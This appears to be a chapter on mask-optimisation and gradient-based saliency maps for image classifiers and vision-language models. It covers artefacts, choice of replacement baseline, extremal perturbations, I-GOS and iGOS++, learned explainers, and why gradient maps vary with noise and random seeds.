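
### Swirls on a cup

A mask can have a low loss without being a plausible explanation. In one example, Fong and Vedaldi made both penalties ten times weaker than usual for a photograph of a cup. The resulting mask had intricate swirls along the rim, and the network no longer recognised the picture. For another photograph, they used the usual penalties but replaced pixels with a constant colour. That mask left a pole in place and added sharp, unnatural marks to the sky.

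Such masks work much like adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a network misclassify them. A mask with one value per pixel can make many small changes at once. If each of 50,176 changes lowers a logit by only 0.0001, together they lower it by about 5. We then learn of a weakness in the network, but little about which parts of an ordinary cup it relies on.

Fong and Vedaldi used four safeguards:

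- Blur as the replacement creates no new colours or hard edges. Constant colours and noise can both produce sharp contrasts, which the search can arrange into a pattern.
- Low resolution leaves only 784 values to choose. Each one covers a block of 8 by 8 pixels, and the smoothing afterwards blurs the borders between blocks, so a fine pattern is impossible.
- Total variation penalises differences between neighbouring mask values. With an exponent of 3, one jump from 0 to 1 costs 1³ = 1, but ten steps of 0.1 cost only 10 × 0.1³ = 0.01.
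- Jitter moves the image slightly relative to the mask at every step, so a pattern that works only in one exact position loses its effect.

Later measurements support the need for some smoothing. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022) compared masks on 500 ImageNet photographs using a "hallucination score", which measures the artificial edges a mask adds to the picture. Pixel masks without a smoothness constraint scored far higher than smooth masks.

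Smoothing also has drawbacks. Brinner and Zarrieß object that a low-resolution, blurred mask cannot have a sharp border even where one would be best. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) found in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* that a stronger total variation penalty removed more artefacts but eventually removed real evidence too. A smooth, blob-shaped mask may therefore reflect the smoothing rather than the shape of the network's evidence.

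Researchers disagree about which objective is safer. Fong and Vedaldi thought deletion masks looked better than preservation masks. They reasoned that the search can always delete some evidence for the class, but may be unable to raise the score without creating artefacts if the network barely recognises the object. Chang and colleagues saw more artefacts with deletion, especially when they filled the gaps with an average colour. Deletion can succeed by raising the probability of any of the other 999 classes, whereas preservation has to support one particular class.

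Both arguments seem right. Chang and colleagues' argument is about how easily the search can exploit artifacts, and it applies most when the replacement is crude. Fong and Vedaldi's applies to photographs where the original score is already low. Both groups judged the masks by looking at maps, so neither result shows which kind of mask is more faithful.

### Do the masks survive simplification?

If a mask's effect depends on a fine pattern, removing the pattern should remove most of that effect. Fong and Vedaldi tested this on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They blurred each learned mask further, thresholded it into an on/off region, and used that region to edit the photograph with blur, a constant colour or noise. The probability of the class fell quickly with all three replacements as they raised the threshold, even though the optimiser had only used blur.

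This is good evidence against the swirl problem, since no fine patterns or half-hidden pixels were left. It is weaker evidence that the masks found the best regions, because a higher threshold also hides more of the image. Showing that would have required a comparison with equally large regions elsewhere.

A second experiment compared the learned masks with other methods instead of random regions. The researchers drew the tightest box around the brightest part of each map, blurred the inside of the box, and recorded the drop in probability. For drops of 80%, 90%, 95% and 99%, the learned masks gave the smallest boxes on average. In one photograph of a truck, contrastive excitation backprop, a modified form of backpropagation, highlighted the rear bumper. Blurring a box around the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850, while blurring a box based on the learned mask lowered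 it sharply.

The masks did less well in the pointing game, which counts how often the brightest point of a map lies on an object of the right class. Fong and Vedaldi used about 20,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes that often contain several objects, and a harder subset where the objects were small and of more than one kind. Grad-CAM, in the table below, combines the activations of a late layer, weighted by gradients.

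| Method | All images | Difficult images |
|---|---|---|
| Always the centre of the image | 27.9% | 17.9% |
| Gradient map | 36.4% | 28.2% |
| Learned mask | 37.5% | 30.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 41.1% | 30.6% |
| Occlusion with grey squares | 44.5% | 36.5% |
| Occlusion with blurred discs | 45.4% | 37.5% |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 51.0% | 42.0% |

A far simpler occlusion method beat the learned masks by seven percentage points, even though Fong and Vedaldi had changed the settings so that the masks would cover more of each object. They had not expected the masks to win, because the smallest deletion isn't necessarily where a person would point. But the test also showed a weakness in the masks, which often failed on very small objects. Fong and Vedaldi blamed the size and smoothness penalties.

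The blurred discs did slightly better than grey squares. Fong and Vedaldi took this as support for replacing pixels with blur, though the patches also differed in shape and softness.

### What to put in the gap

Any replacement destroys some information and adds some of its own. The choice determines which question the score answers:

| Replacement | What remains in the hidden region | Question about the class score |
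|---|---|---|
| Constant colour | A flat patch, often with visible edges | Does it hold if this region is blank? |
| Noise | Random speckle | Does it hold if speckle covers this region? |
| Blur | Coarse colours and shapes | Does it hold without the fine detail? |
| Generated infill | A guess based on the surroundings | Does it hold if something else plausible is here? |

As with integrated gradients, replacing pixels with a constant colour can miss an object that already has that colour. In *Inpainting Insights*, for example, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tested a photograph of a sticking plaster with LIME, which switches segments of an image off at random and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. LIME did not rank the plaster as the most important segment with any of the eight ways they tried of choosing a replacement colour.

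Blurring has a different limitation. *Hide and Seek* (2026) points out that a blurred region typically keeps its average colour, and that some colour from just outside the region can leak in. For example, blurred blue sky is still blue. If a network recognises aeroplanes partly by the blue around them, a mask based on blur will miss the sky, because blurring it hardly changes the network's output.

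Chang and colleagues argued that all three simple replacements produce pictures unlike those in the training data, which makes the network's response hard to interpret. They instead used an inpainting network, which fills a gap with invented content that fits the surroundings. Because a pixel cannot be half hidden from the inpainting network, they gave every pixel a probability of being hidden, drew random on/off masks from these probabilities, filled the gaps, and adjusted the probabilities by gradient descent. The final probabilities form the map. One image took about a minute on a graphics card.

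Generated infill scored best of four replacements when each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs was cropped to a box around the highlighted pixels and enlarged. The score is lower, and therefore better, when the box is small and the network still classifies the crop correctly. Generated infill scored −0.02, compared with 0.73 for noise, 0.77 for blur and 0.84 for the average colour. But measured against boxes drawn by people, it had the highest error of the four, 57.0%, compared with 50.8% to 53.1% for the others. Both results can be right because the network may need only the head of a bird, while a person draws a box around the whole bird.

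Chang and colleagues tried adding an inpainting network to Fong and Vedaldi's method, using a threshold to turn the continuous mask into an on/off mask. On 1,000 photographs, this version scored between 0.54 and 1.43 on the crop measure, depending on the threshold, while Chang and colleagues' own method scored −0.09.

Inpainting can restore what the mask was supposed to remove. Lindl and colleagues masked three rose hips in a photograph, but the mask left thin traces of them at its border. The inpainting network used these traces to paint the rose hips back in, and the classifier's confidence stayed high. Widening the mask by 8 pixels removed the rose hips, and confidence dropped sharply.

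The same could happen even with careful borders. If the mask hides a goose's head but leaves its body visible, a good inpainting network will probably fill in another goose head, and the class score will hardly change. This shows that the head adds little to what the body already reveals, but not whether the network uses the head when it is visible.

Sometimes a narrower replacement is best. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) mentions medical work that replaces a lesion with realistic healthy tissue, which gives the comparison a doctor would care about.

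In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested 11 replacements and found a trade-off, in which those that removed more information also produced images less like the ones the network was trained on. For most of the replacements they examined, the network confidently assigned a class even to an image made entirely of replacement values. Brinner and Zarrieß addressed a similar concern by averaging the objective over several baseline images, so that a mask cannot depend on the peculiarities of one. This seems sensible, but the mask still depends on which baselines are averaged, so a user should report them.

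### Fixing the area

The weights λ₁ and λ₂ balance a class score, a number of pixels and a degree of smoothness, which have no common unit, as Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) point out in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*. As a result, there is no clear way to compare masks learned with different weights.

They removed the trade-off by fixing the mask's area in advance. For a given share of the image, the optimiser searches for the smooth mask of exactly that size that keeps the score highest. They repeated the search for 5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the image. The extremal perturbation is the smallest of these masks that reaches a chosen score, which they set to the logit of the unmasked photograph.

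To enforce the area, the program sorts the mask values and compares them with the sorted values of an ideal on/off mask. Take a mask with five values and a target area of 40%:

| | Values |
|---|---|
| Mask | 0.9, 0.1, 0, 1, 0.2 |
| Sorted mask | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 1 |
| Target | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 |

The squared differences add up to 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.06. Only a mask with two ones and three zeros brings the sum to zero, so this one term both controls the area and discourages half-hidden pixels. The sum also has a weight, but Fong and colleagues made it as large as the arithmetic allowed. They started it at 300 and doubled it twice during 1,600 steps of gradient descent. Sarpong and Commey note that fixing the area avoids the sensitivity to λ.

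To make the mask smooth, the method spreads each value in a coarse mask to its neighbours with decreasing strength, and every pixel takes approximately the largest value that reaches it. A 1 therefore stays a 1, and the mask cannot change more sharply from pixel to pixel than the spreading pattern does. Ordinary blurring would reduce an isolated 1, making an on/off mask impossible.

Comparing masks of different areas shows the order of importance of an image's parts. For a banjo, the 5% mask kept part of the fretboard, and larger masks added more of the instrument. For a photograph of a porcupine, keeping about 15% of the image gave a higher "porcupine" logit than the full photograph, and removing about 20% lowered the logit to roughly the level of a completely blurred image. The higher logit could mean that the background lowers the "porcupine" logit, or that the optimiser found a region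 the network responds to unusually strongly.

Fong and colleagues also tested whether, among masks smaller than the extremal one, a larger mask always scored at least as high as a smaller one. This held for 98.45% of the ImageNet validation photographs, which they took as a sign that the network usually accumulates evidence steadily. The result is weaker support for that claim if they used only the six areas above, because a photograph whose extremal area was 5% or 10% would have had fewer than two smaller masks to compare and so would have passed automatically.

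In the pointing game, the new masks did much better than gradient maps and about as well as Grad-CAM. VGG16 and ResNet-50 are two standard classifiers, and VOC is another collection of photographs with labelled objects. The conference version of the paper gives slightly different numbers because Fong and colleagues combined preservation with deletion in that version.

| Method | VOC, VGG16 | VOC, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
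|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the centre | 69.6% | 69.6% | 27.8% | 27.8% |
| Gradient map | 76.3% | 72.3% | 37.7% | 35.0% |
| Grad-CAM | 86.6% | 90.4% | 54.2% | 57.3% |
| Extremal masks, preservation | 88.0% | 88.9% | 51.5% | 56.5% |
| Extremal masks, combined | 88.7% | 86.3% | 53.4% | 55.7% |

An on/off mask has no brightest point, so for this test the researchers added up the masks for four small areas and blurred the sum. The scores therefore apply to the combined masks, not to any single extremal perturbation.

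The user no longer has to balance penalties, but still chooses the replacement, the smoothness, the list of areas and the score to reach, so Fong and colleagues are somewhat generous in describing the method as free of tunable settings. They also state that no smaller mask can reach that score. This is true by definition, but the program may return a larger mask than necessary, because it tries only a few sizes and gradient descent may miss the best mask of a given size.

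Fixing the area doesn't remove the ambiguity in the two-patch example either. If the mask must keep half the image, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are still equally good. If it must delete half, hiding either patch leaves the score at 1, so the score can't guide the search.

Later work has restricted the mask further. *Extremal Contours* (Karimzadeh, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) defines the mask's border as a smooth closed curve around a movable centre, described by 13 numbers at the usual setting. So few numbers leave little room for an adversarial pattern. In the paper's demonstration, searches from nine different starting positions all ended on the same object.

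One comparison of the curves with extremal masks used 100 photographs each from COCO and ImageNet, and measured the share of the highlighted area that lay on the labelled object. With ResNet-50, the curves scored 0.60 on COCO against 0.51 for extremal masks, and 0.78 on ImageNet against 0.81, with overlapping confidence intervals in both cases. The curves cannot follow an object with a hole or a deep notch, and they fit long, thin objects badly.

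Both methods are slow. Computing a curve took 8.6 seconds per image and an extremal mask 6.1 seconds, compared with 0.1 seconds for integrated gradients on the same graphics card.

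## Guiding the mask search with integrated gradients

A mask search that takes hundreds of small steps is slow, and it can still end at a bad mask. Qi, Khorram and Li (2020), in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, show two failures of Fong and Vedaldi's method. The mask for a yawl, a kind of sailing boat, settled on a person, and the mask for an impala settled on the grass. They attribute these failures to local optima, masks that no small change can improve even though a very different mask would be better. Their method, I-GOS, guides the search with gradients from a series of masks between the current one and one that hides the whole image.

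### Why the search stalls

The earlier example of a search that gets stuck at (1, 1) was the saturated score min(x₁ + x₂, 1). With a baseline of zero, the masked score is min(m₁ + m₂, 1). For a size penalty of λ = 0.05 per input, the deletion loss is:

| Mask (m₁, m₂) | Score | Size penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.9, 0.9) | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.05 | 1.05 |
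| (0.2, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Hiding both inputs is by far the best choice, but the loss rises slightly before it falls, and ordinary gradient descent responds only to the initial rise.

However, we already know one mask with a low score. If every mask value is 0, the network receives only the baseline image, which the user has chosen because the network does not recognise the class in it. I-GOS therefore scales the current mask down towards 0 in S equal steps, usually 20, and averages the gradients:

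(1/S) · Σ_s ∂f(x̂(s/S · m))/∂m, for s = 1 to S

Here x̂(m) is the image under the mask m. In the example, the scaled masks run from (0.05, 0.05) to (1, 1), and the score changes only below (0.5, 0.5). At a scale α below 0.5, each derivative is α, because a small change to m₁ changes the scaled mask by α times as much. The average over all scales is about 0.125. Subtracting the penalty of 0.05 leaves 0.075 for each input, so a descent step now lowers both mask values. A step size of 14 would lower them by 1.05, taking them to their minimum of 0 and the loss to 0.1.

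The averaged gradient does not always help. If λ is 0.3, the penalty outweighs the 0.125 and the search stays at (1, 1), although hiding both inputs would still lower the loss from 1 to 0.6.

The formula is also the exact gradient of the average score over all the scaled masks. I-GOS escapes the flat region because this average still slopes there. The drawback is that the network's responses to faded or blurred versions of the photograph partly guide the search. Qi and colleagues proved that for a quadratic score with its minimum at the baseline, averaging only rescales the ordinary gradient, so any benefit comes from the more irregular shape of a real network's score.

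### The algorithm

I-GOS starts with a mask of ones and repeats four steps:

1. Compute the score's gradient at the 20 scaled masks, adding fresh random noise to the photograph each time, and average the results.
2. Add the ordinary gradients of the size and total variation penalties at the current mask.
3. Choose a step size by line search, which means trying a large step first and shrinking it until the loss falls enough.
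4. Take the step and clip every mask value to between 0 and 1.

The search usually takes 10 to 20 rounds.

The penalties need no averaging, because their job is to hold the search back from the fully hidden image. With F for the whole loss, G for the combined gradient and η for the step size, the line search accepts a step if

F(m − ηG) − F(m) ≤ −ηβ‖G‖²

If G were the true gradient of F, a small step would lower the loss by roughly η‖G‖². Qi and colleagues set β to 0.0001, so a step passes if it lowers the loss by at least a ten-thousandth of that amount. If no step size passes, the program takes the smallest one allowed. Trying large steps first matters in the example above, because a short step to (0.9, 0.9) raises the loss while a long step to (0, 0) lowers it.

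The baseline matters more here than in an ordinary mask search because the path has to end at a low score. Qi and colleagues found that the blur Petsiuk and colleagues used did not always reduce the network's confidence to zero, so they used a stronger blur.

### Results on ImageNet

Qi and colleagues tested I-GOS on 5,000 ImageNet validation photographs. The table gives deletion and insertion scores for VGG19 with 224-by-224 maps, and running times for ResNet-50 on one graphics card. RISE, by Petsiuk and colleagues, averages thousands of random masks, weighting each by the class score the network gives the masked image.

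| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-GOS | 0.034 | 0.525 | 6.1 |
| Plain mask | 0.048 | 0.416 | 17.0 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.514 | 61.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.066 | 0.255 | under 1 |

I-GOS did best on both scores, though the deletion score is close to what it optimises. It was faster than the plain mask search because it averaged only 13 rounds of 20 gradients each, or about 260 gradients, while the plain search could run for 500 steps.

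The losses are better evidence that I-GOS searches more effectively, because both methods minimise the same quantity. With masks of 28 by 28 values, I-GOS reached a lower total loss at all three penalty settings. With the weakest penalties, the loss was 0.224 for I-GOS and 0.335 for the plain mask.

### What each part contributes

Qi and colleagues also ran I-GOS on VGG19 with one part removed at a time. The last row repeats the plain mask for comparison.

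| Version | Deletion, 224 × 224 | Insertion, 224 × 224 | Deletion, 28 × 28 | Insertion, 28 × 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full I-GOS | 0.034 | 0.525 | 0.090 | 0.570 |
| No total variation | 0.031 | 0.371 | 0.084 | 0.518 |
| No noise | 0.056 | 0.419 | 0.087 | 0.563 |
| Fixed step size | 0.039 | 0.502 | 0.091 | 0.540 |
| Plain mask | 0.048 | 0.416 | 0.106 | 0.534 |

At full resolution, I-GOS without noise is no better than the plain mask on insertion and worse on deletion, so its advantage at this resolution seems to depend heavily on the noise. At 28 by 28 it keeps most of its advantage without noise, probably because a coarse mask already rules out fine patterns. No version combines the noise and the line search with the ordinary gradient, so the table does not show how much the averaging contributes by itself.

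Removing total variation slightly improves the deletion score but greatly worsens the insertion score, which is a warning sign of an artefact. Many scattered changes can produce a good deletion score by disrupting an object enough that the network stops recognising it. For a good insertion score, the network has to recognise the object from those same pixels when the rest of the image is blurred. In a photograph of a daddy longlegs, I-GOS with noise highlighted the entire legs. Without noise, the mask seemed only to break each leg, and the insertion score was worse.

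However, a mask can have a poor insertion score without being an artefact. A deletion mask for the product x₁x₂ hides only one of the two necessary inputs, so it marks real but incomplete evidence.

Qi and colleagues did not prove that I-GOS converges. They never saw it diverge, but it sometimes stopped at a local optimum. They also found that optimised masks usually work badly when the network's confidence in the class is below 0.01 or its prediction is wrong. In one failure, the insertion curve stayed flat until nearly every pixel had been restored. XAITK's *Integrated-Gradient Optimized Saliency Maps (iGOS++/I-GOS)*, a guide to the software, gives the same warning for I-GOS and its successor. When confidence is below 0.01, a deletion mask has almost no score to remove. The problem with wrong predictions is more serious in practice, because developers often most want to explain those.

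### Requiring the evidence to be sufficient

Khorram, Lawson and Li introduced the successor to I-GOS in *iGOS++* (2020), objecting that earlier mask optimisation had only removed evidence from the image. Their retrospective, *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), describes I-GOS masks that break the important features without covering them, especially at high resolution.

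iGOS++ learns a deletion mask d and a second mask p whose hidden pixels should be enough to restore the score. The final mask m is their product, pixel by pixel. Writing f(m) for the score under mask m, the objective to minimise is

f(d) − f(1 − p) + f(m) − f(1 − m) + penalties

The mask 1 − m shows only what m hides. For the product x₁x₂ with a penalty of λ per hidden input, the pure deletion objective is lower when m hides one input (λ) than when it hides both (2λ). With f(m) − f(1 − m), hiding one input still gives λ, but hiding both gives 2λ − 1, which is lower for any λ below 1, so the mask marks both inputs.

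The smoothness penalty also changed. Bilateral total variation multiplies the penalty for each change in the mask by exp(−(colour difference)²/σ²). A change between pixels of the same colour receives the full penalty, while a change across a colour difference of 2σ receives about 2% of it. This discourages scattered masks, but it also draws the mask's borders towards edges in the photograph, so a crisp outline may come partly from the photograph rather than the network.

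Adding the insertion term raised the average insertion score from 66% to 73% for masks of 7 by 7 values, and from 59% to 72% for masks of 28 by 28 and 224 by 224. The fine resolution was useful on a network that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Grad-CAM's coarse map highlighted the chest, whereas iGOS++ sometimes highlighted a printed character in the corner. The researchers confirmed that the network classified some patients as having COVID-19 from the character alone. After they removed such characters from the data, the classifiers generalised significantly better.

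The retrospective also reports that the optimisers still missed some good masks. The researchers ran a beam search on a 7 by 7 grid of patches, extending several promising combinations at once, to find the smallest ones that kept at least 90% of the network's original confidence. A fifth of the patches or less was enough for about 80% of 5,000 ImageNet photographs, which was significantly better than I-GOS. About 30% of the photographs had more than one such combination, even when any two combinations could share at most one patch.

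A single mask does not show this redundancy. In a study where people predicted how the network would respond to partly covered photographs, heatmaps from Grad-CAM and I-GOS did not help significantly. A diagram of several sufficient combinations raised accuracy from 57% to 86%, though people took 70% longer to use it.

### Masks for vision-language models

A vision-language model answers questions about an image in free text, so it provides no single class score to lower. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, adapted iGOS++ by building a score from the answer's tokens, the words and word fragments that the model produces one at a time. For each token, they computed

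log P(token | photograph) − log P(token | blurred photograph)

given the question and the preceding tokens. In an answer naming Leonardo da Vinci as a painter, the later fragments of his name are easy to predict from the earlier ones, so blurring hardly affects them. Xing and colleagues kept only tokens with a large difference, always left out the first token, and used the sum of the remaining log-probabilities as the score.

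They also went back to a single mask for both deletion and insertion. Separate masks scored slightly better on average but took 19.1 seconds per example instead of 7.4. To make a local optimum less likely, they added a simple convex penalty that fades out during the search.

On MMVP, a set of 300 questions about images that a common vision encoder confuses, masks guided by integrated gradients had a deletion score of 0.366 and an insertion score of 0.811 for the model LLaVA-1.5. Grad-CAM scored 0.679 and 0.441, and a method designed for transformers scored 0.401 and 0.805. These results exclude questions that the models could answer almost as confidently without the image, which left only 35% of the MMVP questions. For a quarter of the full set, blurring the whole image lowered the probability of LLaVA-1.5's answer by less than 30%. A saliency map would mean little in such a case, so comparing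 the answer's probability with and without the image is a sensible first check.

In some of the remaining maps, the model based correct answers on regions that people considered irrelevant. Changing the vision component altered the maps significantly (p = 0.0008), while changing the size of the language model did not (p = 0.121).

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, give up gradients altogether, arguing that in these models they are unreliable guides to causal influence. Their method, TRACE, divides the image into regions and looks for the best mask that keeps exactly k of them. There are more than four billion ways to choose 8 regions out of 64, so it samples:

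1. Draw random masks with k regions each.
2. Run the model on every masked image and keep the highest-scoring masks.
3. Make the regions in those masks more likely in the next draw.
4. After a fixed number of rounds, return the best mask found.

Because TRACE scores whole combinations of regions, it can find regions that matter only together, which a greedy search can miss because it adds the best single region at each step. Gu and colleagues used TRACE to correct hallucinations in RePOPE, a test that asks models whether particular objects are in a picture. A single mask corrected 94.44% of the cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and 96.00% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The masks can therefore change a model's answer, but measuring how much the choice of regions matters would require a comparison with random masks of the same size.

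*Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures how strongly the model's internal state at each image position favours a given word, without using masks. It does this for several transformed versions of the image and averages the resulting maps.

### Learning to predict the ranking

All the mask methods above run a new search for each image. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a second network, the explainer, to produce a map in one pass. The explainer's training objective is the deletion score minus the insertion score, averaged over many images.

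Both scores are hard to optimize with gradient descent because they depend on the order of the pixels. A tiny change to the map usually leaves the order unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Schinagl and colleagues replaced the strict ranking with a soft one, in which two regions with nearly equal values share their places in the order. A small change to a value then shifts the shares slightly, which changes the score, and the explainer can learn from that change. To discourage adversarial patterns, they ranked grid cells instead of single pixels and varied the grid's size and position during training.

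They called the method AHA and tested it on a vision transformer using all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, averaging over black, grey and blurred replacements. TIS removes groups of patches from the transformer's input, and MDA optimises a ranking of patches separately for each image.

| Method | Deletion | Insertion | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.186 | 0.554 | 0.251 |
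| MDA | 0.156 | 0.611 | 13.645 |
| TIS | 0.142 | 0.638 | 1.167 |
| AHA, one pass | 0.138 | 0.611 | 0.016 |
| AHA, three refinement steps | 0.121 | 0.649 | 0.547 |

The refinement steps briefly train the explainer further on each image. The initial training took about 4.5 hours on four graphics cards, and every new network needs its own explainer. With the initial training included, AHA becomes faster than MDA after about 1,200 maps and faster than TIS after about 14,000.

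The explainer is fast because its single pass doesn't use the explained network. It receives only the image and a class label, and predicts what the network responds to from what the explainer learned in training. Schinagl and colleagues showed that this prediction can fail when the network changes. They retrained the vision transformer with a small white circle in every training photograph of sunglasses, and it then correctly classified every test photograph of sunglasses with a circle. An explainer trained on the original network highlighted ordinary features of the class and missed the circle. As they refined the map over up to five steps, using gradients from the altered network, the highlighting moved to the circle.

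## Why maps change when the image barely does

A network can give two nearly identical images almost the same score and still have very different gradients at them. The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x) shows how this can happen with a single pixel x between 0 and 1. The sine term is a ripple that moves the output by at most 0.01. The slope, however, is

f′(x) = 1 + 10 cos(1000x)

which swings between −9 and 11. It is 11 at x = 0 and −9 at x = 0.00314. These two inputs differ by less than one brightness level of an ordinary digital photograph (1/255, or 0.0039), and their outputs differ by only 0.003. Taking absolute values doesn't help much, because the slope passes through 0 on the way, at about x = 0.00167.

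The swing in the slope is the ripple's height times its frequency. A ripple with 1/100 the height and 100 times the frequency would be even harder to notice in the output, but the slope would swing just as far. So a stable prediction is not evidence of a stable gradient. The ripple has little effect over larger steps. Between any x and x + 0.1, the average slope is between 0.8 and 1.2.

Training does not rule out such ripples, because it rewards correct outputs and usually puts no direct limit on slopes. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, proved that two classifiers can assign the same label to every image and have completely unrelated gradients almost everywhere. Suppose a positive score means "dog" and a negative score means "not dog". We can make a new score from any wavy function g with values between −1 and 1 by adding 2 to g wherever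 the original classifier answers "dog" and subtracting 2 everywhere else. The new score has the same sign as the old one but the same gradient as g, because adding a constant does not change a slope. Only an arbitrarily thin strip along the border between the classes needs different treatment. The proof does not show that training usually produces such classifiers.

### Where real networks get their ripples

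A ReLU network has many linear pieces, and its gradient can jump wherever the image crosses from one piece to the next. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied this effect in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, using networks with one input, one output, 200 ReLUs per layer and random weights. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2.

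With one hidden layer, each ReLU switches on at its own threshold and adds its weight to the slope. The slope therefore changed like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar slopes. With 24 layers, the slope looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

Their explanation counts paths through the network. The gradient is a sum over all paths on which every ReLU is switched on. Balduzzi and colleagues assumed that each input switches on half the ReLUs in a layer, and that two inputs have a quarter of the layer in common. A ReLU that is on for one input then has a 50% chance of being on for the other, so the share of common paths halves with every layer. The correlation between the two gradients after L layers is

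1/2^L

or about 0.001 for 10 layers. Residual networks, in which skip connections carry each layer's input past the layer and add it to the output, lose correlation much more slowly. When they also rescale the values in each layer (batch normalisation), the correlation falls roughly as 1/√L, which is still 0.1 after 100 layers.

Balduzzi and colleagues found the same pattern in convolutional networks of 2 to 50 layers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. As depth increased, gradients came to resemble noise much faster in the networks without skip connections.

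These results probably overstate the problem for a trained classifier. They describe untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect. The formula also describes typical pairs of inputs, whereas a photograph and a barely altered copy activate mostly the same ReLUs, so the correlation between their gradients should be far higher than 1/2^L.

How far the gradient can turn over a short distance depends on more than the number of jumps. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues, 2019) relates it to curvature. All images with the same score form a surface in the space of images, and the gradient is perpendicular to that surface. The more sharply the surface curves, the more the gradient turns as the image moves along it.

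For the score x₁² + x₂², these surfaces are circles around the origin. A step of 0.0157 along a circle of radius 1 turns the gradient by about 1 degree. The same step along a circle of radius 0.01 turns it by 90 degrees. In general,

‖n(p) − n(q)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d(p, q)

where n is the gradient scaled to length 1, λ_max is the largest curvature nearby, and d is the distance between the images p and q along the surface. For a circle, the curvature is 1 divided by the radius.

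In a ReLU network the surface has sharp kinks, where the curvature is infinite and the bound is useless. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore proved a finite limit for softplus, a rounded version of ReLU:

softplus_β(z) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βz))

With softplus, the largest curvature is at most β times a constant that depends on the network's weights. A smaller β gives a rounder corner. Between z = −0.1 and z = 0.1, the slope of ReLU jumps from 0 to 1, but the slope of softplus with β = 1 rises only from 0.475 to 0.525. The bound on curvature is only an upper limit, so high curvature allows an unstable gradient but doesn't guarantee one. High curvature also makes it possible to deliberately alter a map without changing the prediction.

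*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) describes the instability in terms of frequencies. A reasonably well-behaved score is a sum of waves, much as a sound is. The derivative of sin(ωx) is ω cos(ωx), so differentiation multiplies the height of each wave by its frequency. A ripple of height 0.01 and frequency 1000 therefore contributes up to 10 to the slope, while the main trend contributes only 1. For squared gradients, the strength of each wave grows with the square of its frequency.

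"Frequency" here means how rapidly the score rises and falls as a pixel's value changes, not fine detail in the photograph. A sharp corner like ReLU's contains waves of every frequency, so a ReLU network's score always has high frequencies for the gradient to amplify. How much this matters in a trained network has to be measured.

### How far the maps move

Smilkov and colleagues changed a photograph in small steps into a copy with faint random noise (standard deviation 0.01) and tracked the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values. The first and last images looked the same to a person, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. The derivatives still fluctuated strongly, even relative to the largest derivative in the map.

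That example covers one pixel of one photograph. In *SAM*, Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) compared the gradient maps of 1,735 ImageNet photographs with those of noisy copies. They tested GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and robust versions of both. A robust network has had adversarial training, in which it learns from images altered, within a small limit, to reduce its accuracy as much as possible.

The rank correlation between the two maps, which compares how they order the pixels, was about 36 times as high for the robust networks as for the ordinary ones. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the average for the ordinary networks was at most about 0.03, which means the noise changed their pixel rankings almost completely.

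However, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, which Bansal and colleagues call a large amount. Rank correlation also gives every pixel equal weight, including the thousands with derivatives close to zero, so two maps could have a low rank correlation and still share their brightest region.

Retraining a network with a different random seed also changes its maps, even for the same image. The seed sets the starting weights and usually the order of the training images, and the choice of seed is arbitrary. Black and colleagues trained 200 networks with different seeds on each of two image collections, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and microscope images of colon tissue. As a baseline, they also compared the gradient maps of different images in the same network.

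| | Different images, same network | Same image, different seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Clothes: overlap of the five top pixels | 0% | 26% |
| Clothes: correlation | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Clothes: structural similarity | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Colon tissue: overlap of the five top pixels | 0% | 63% |
| Colon tissue: correlation | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| Colon tissue: structural similarity | 0.18 | 0.82 |

Structural similarity compares local patterns in two pictures and equals 1 when the pictures are identical. Two networks' maps of the same shirt scored lower on this measure than one network's maps of two different garments, even though the networks agreed on the label for about 94% of the test images. The maps for the tissue images stayed similar after retraining, so large variation between seeds is common but not inevitable.

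Removing one picture from the training set can also change the maps. Two Fashion-MNIST networks whose training sets differed only by one missing picture produced maps with an average structural similarity of 0.62.

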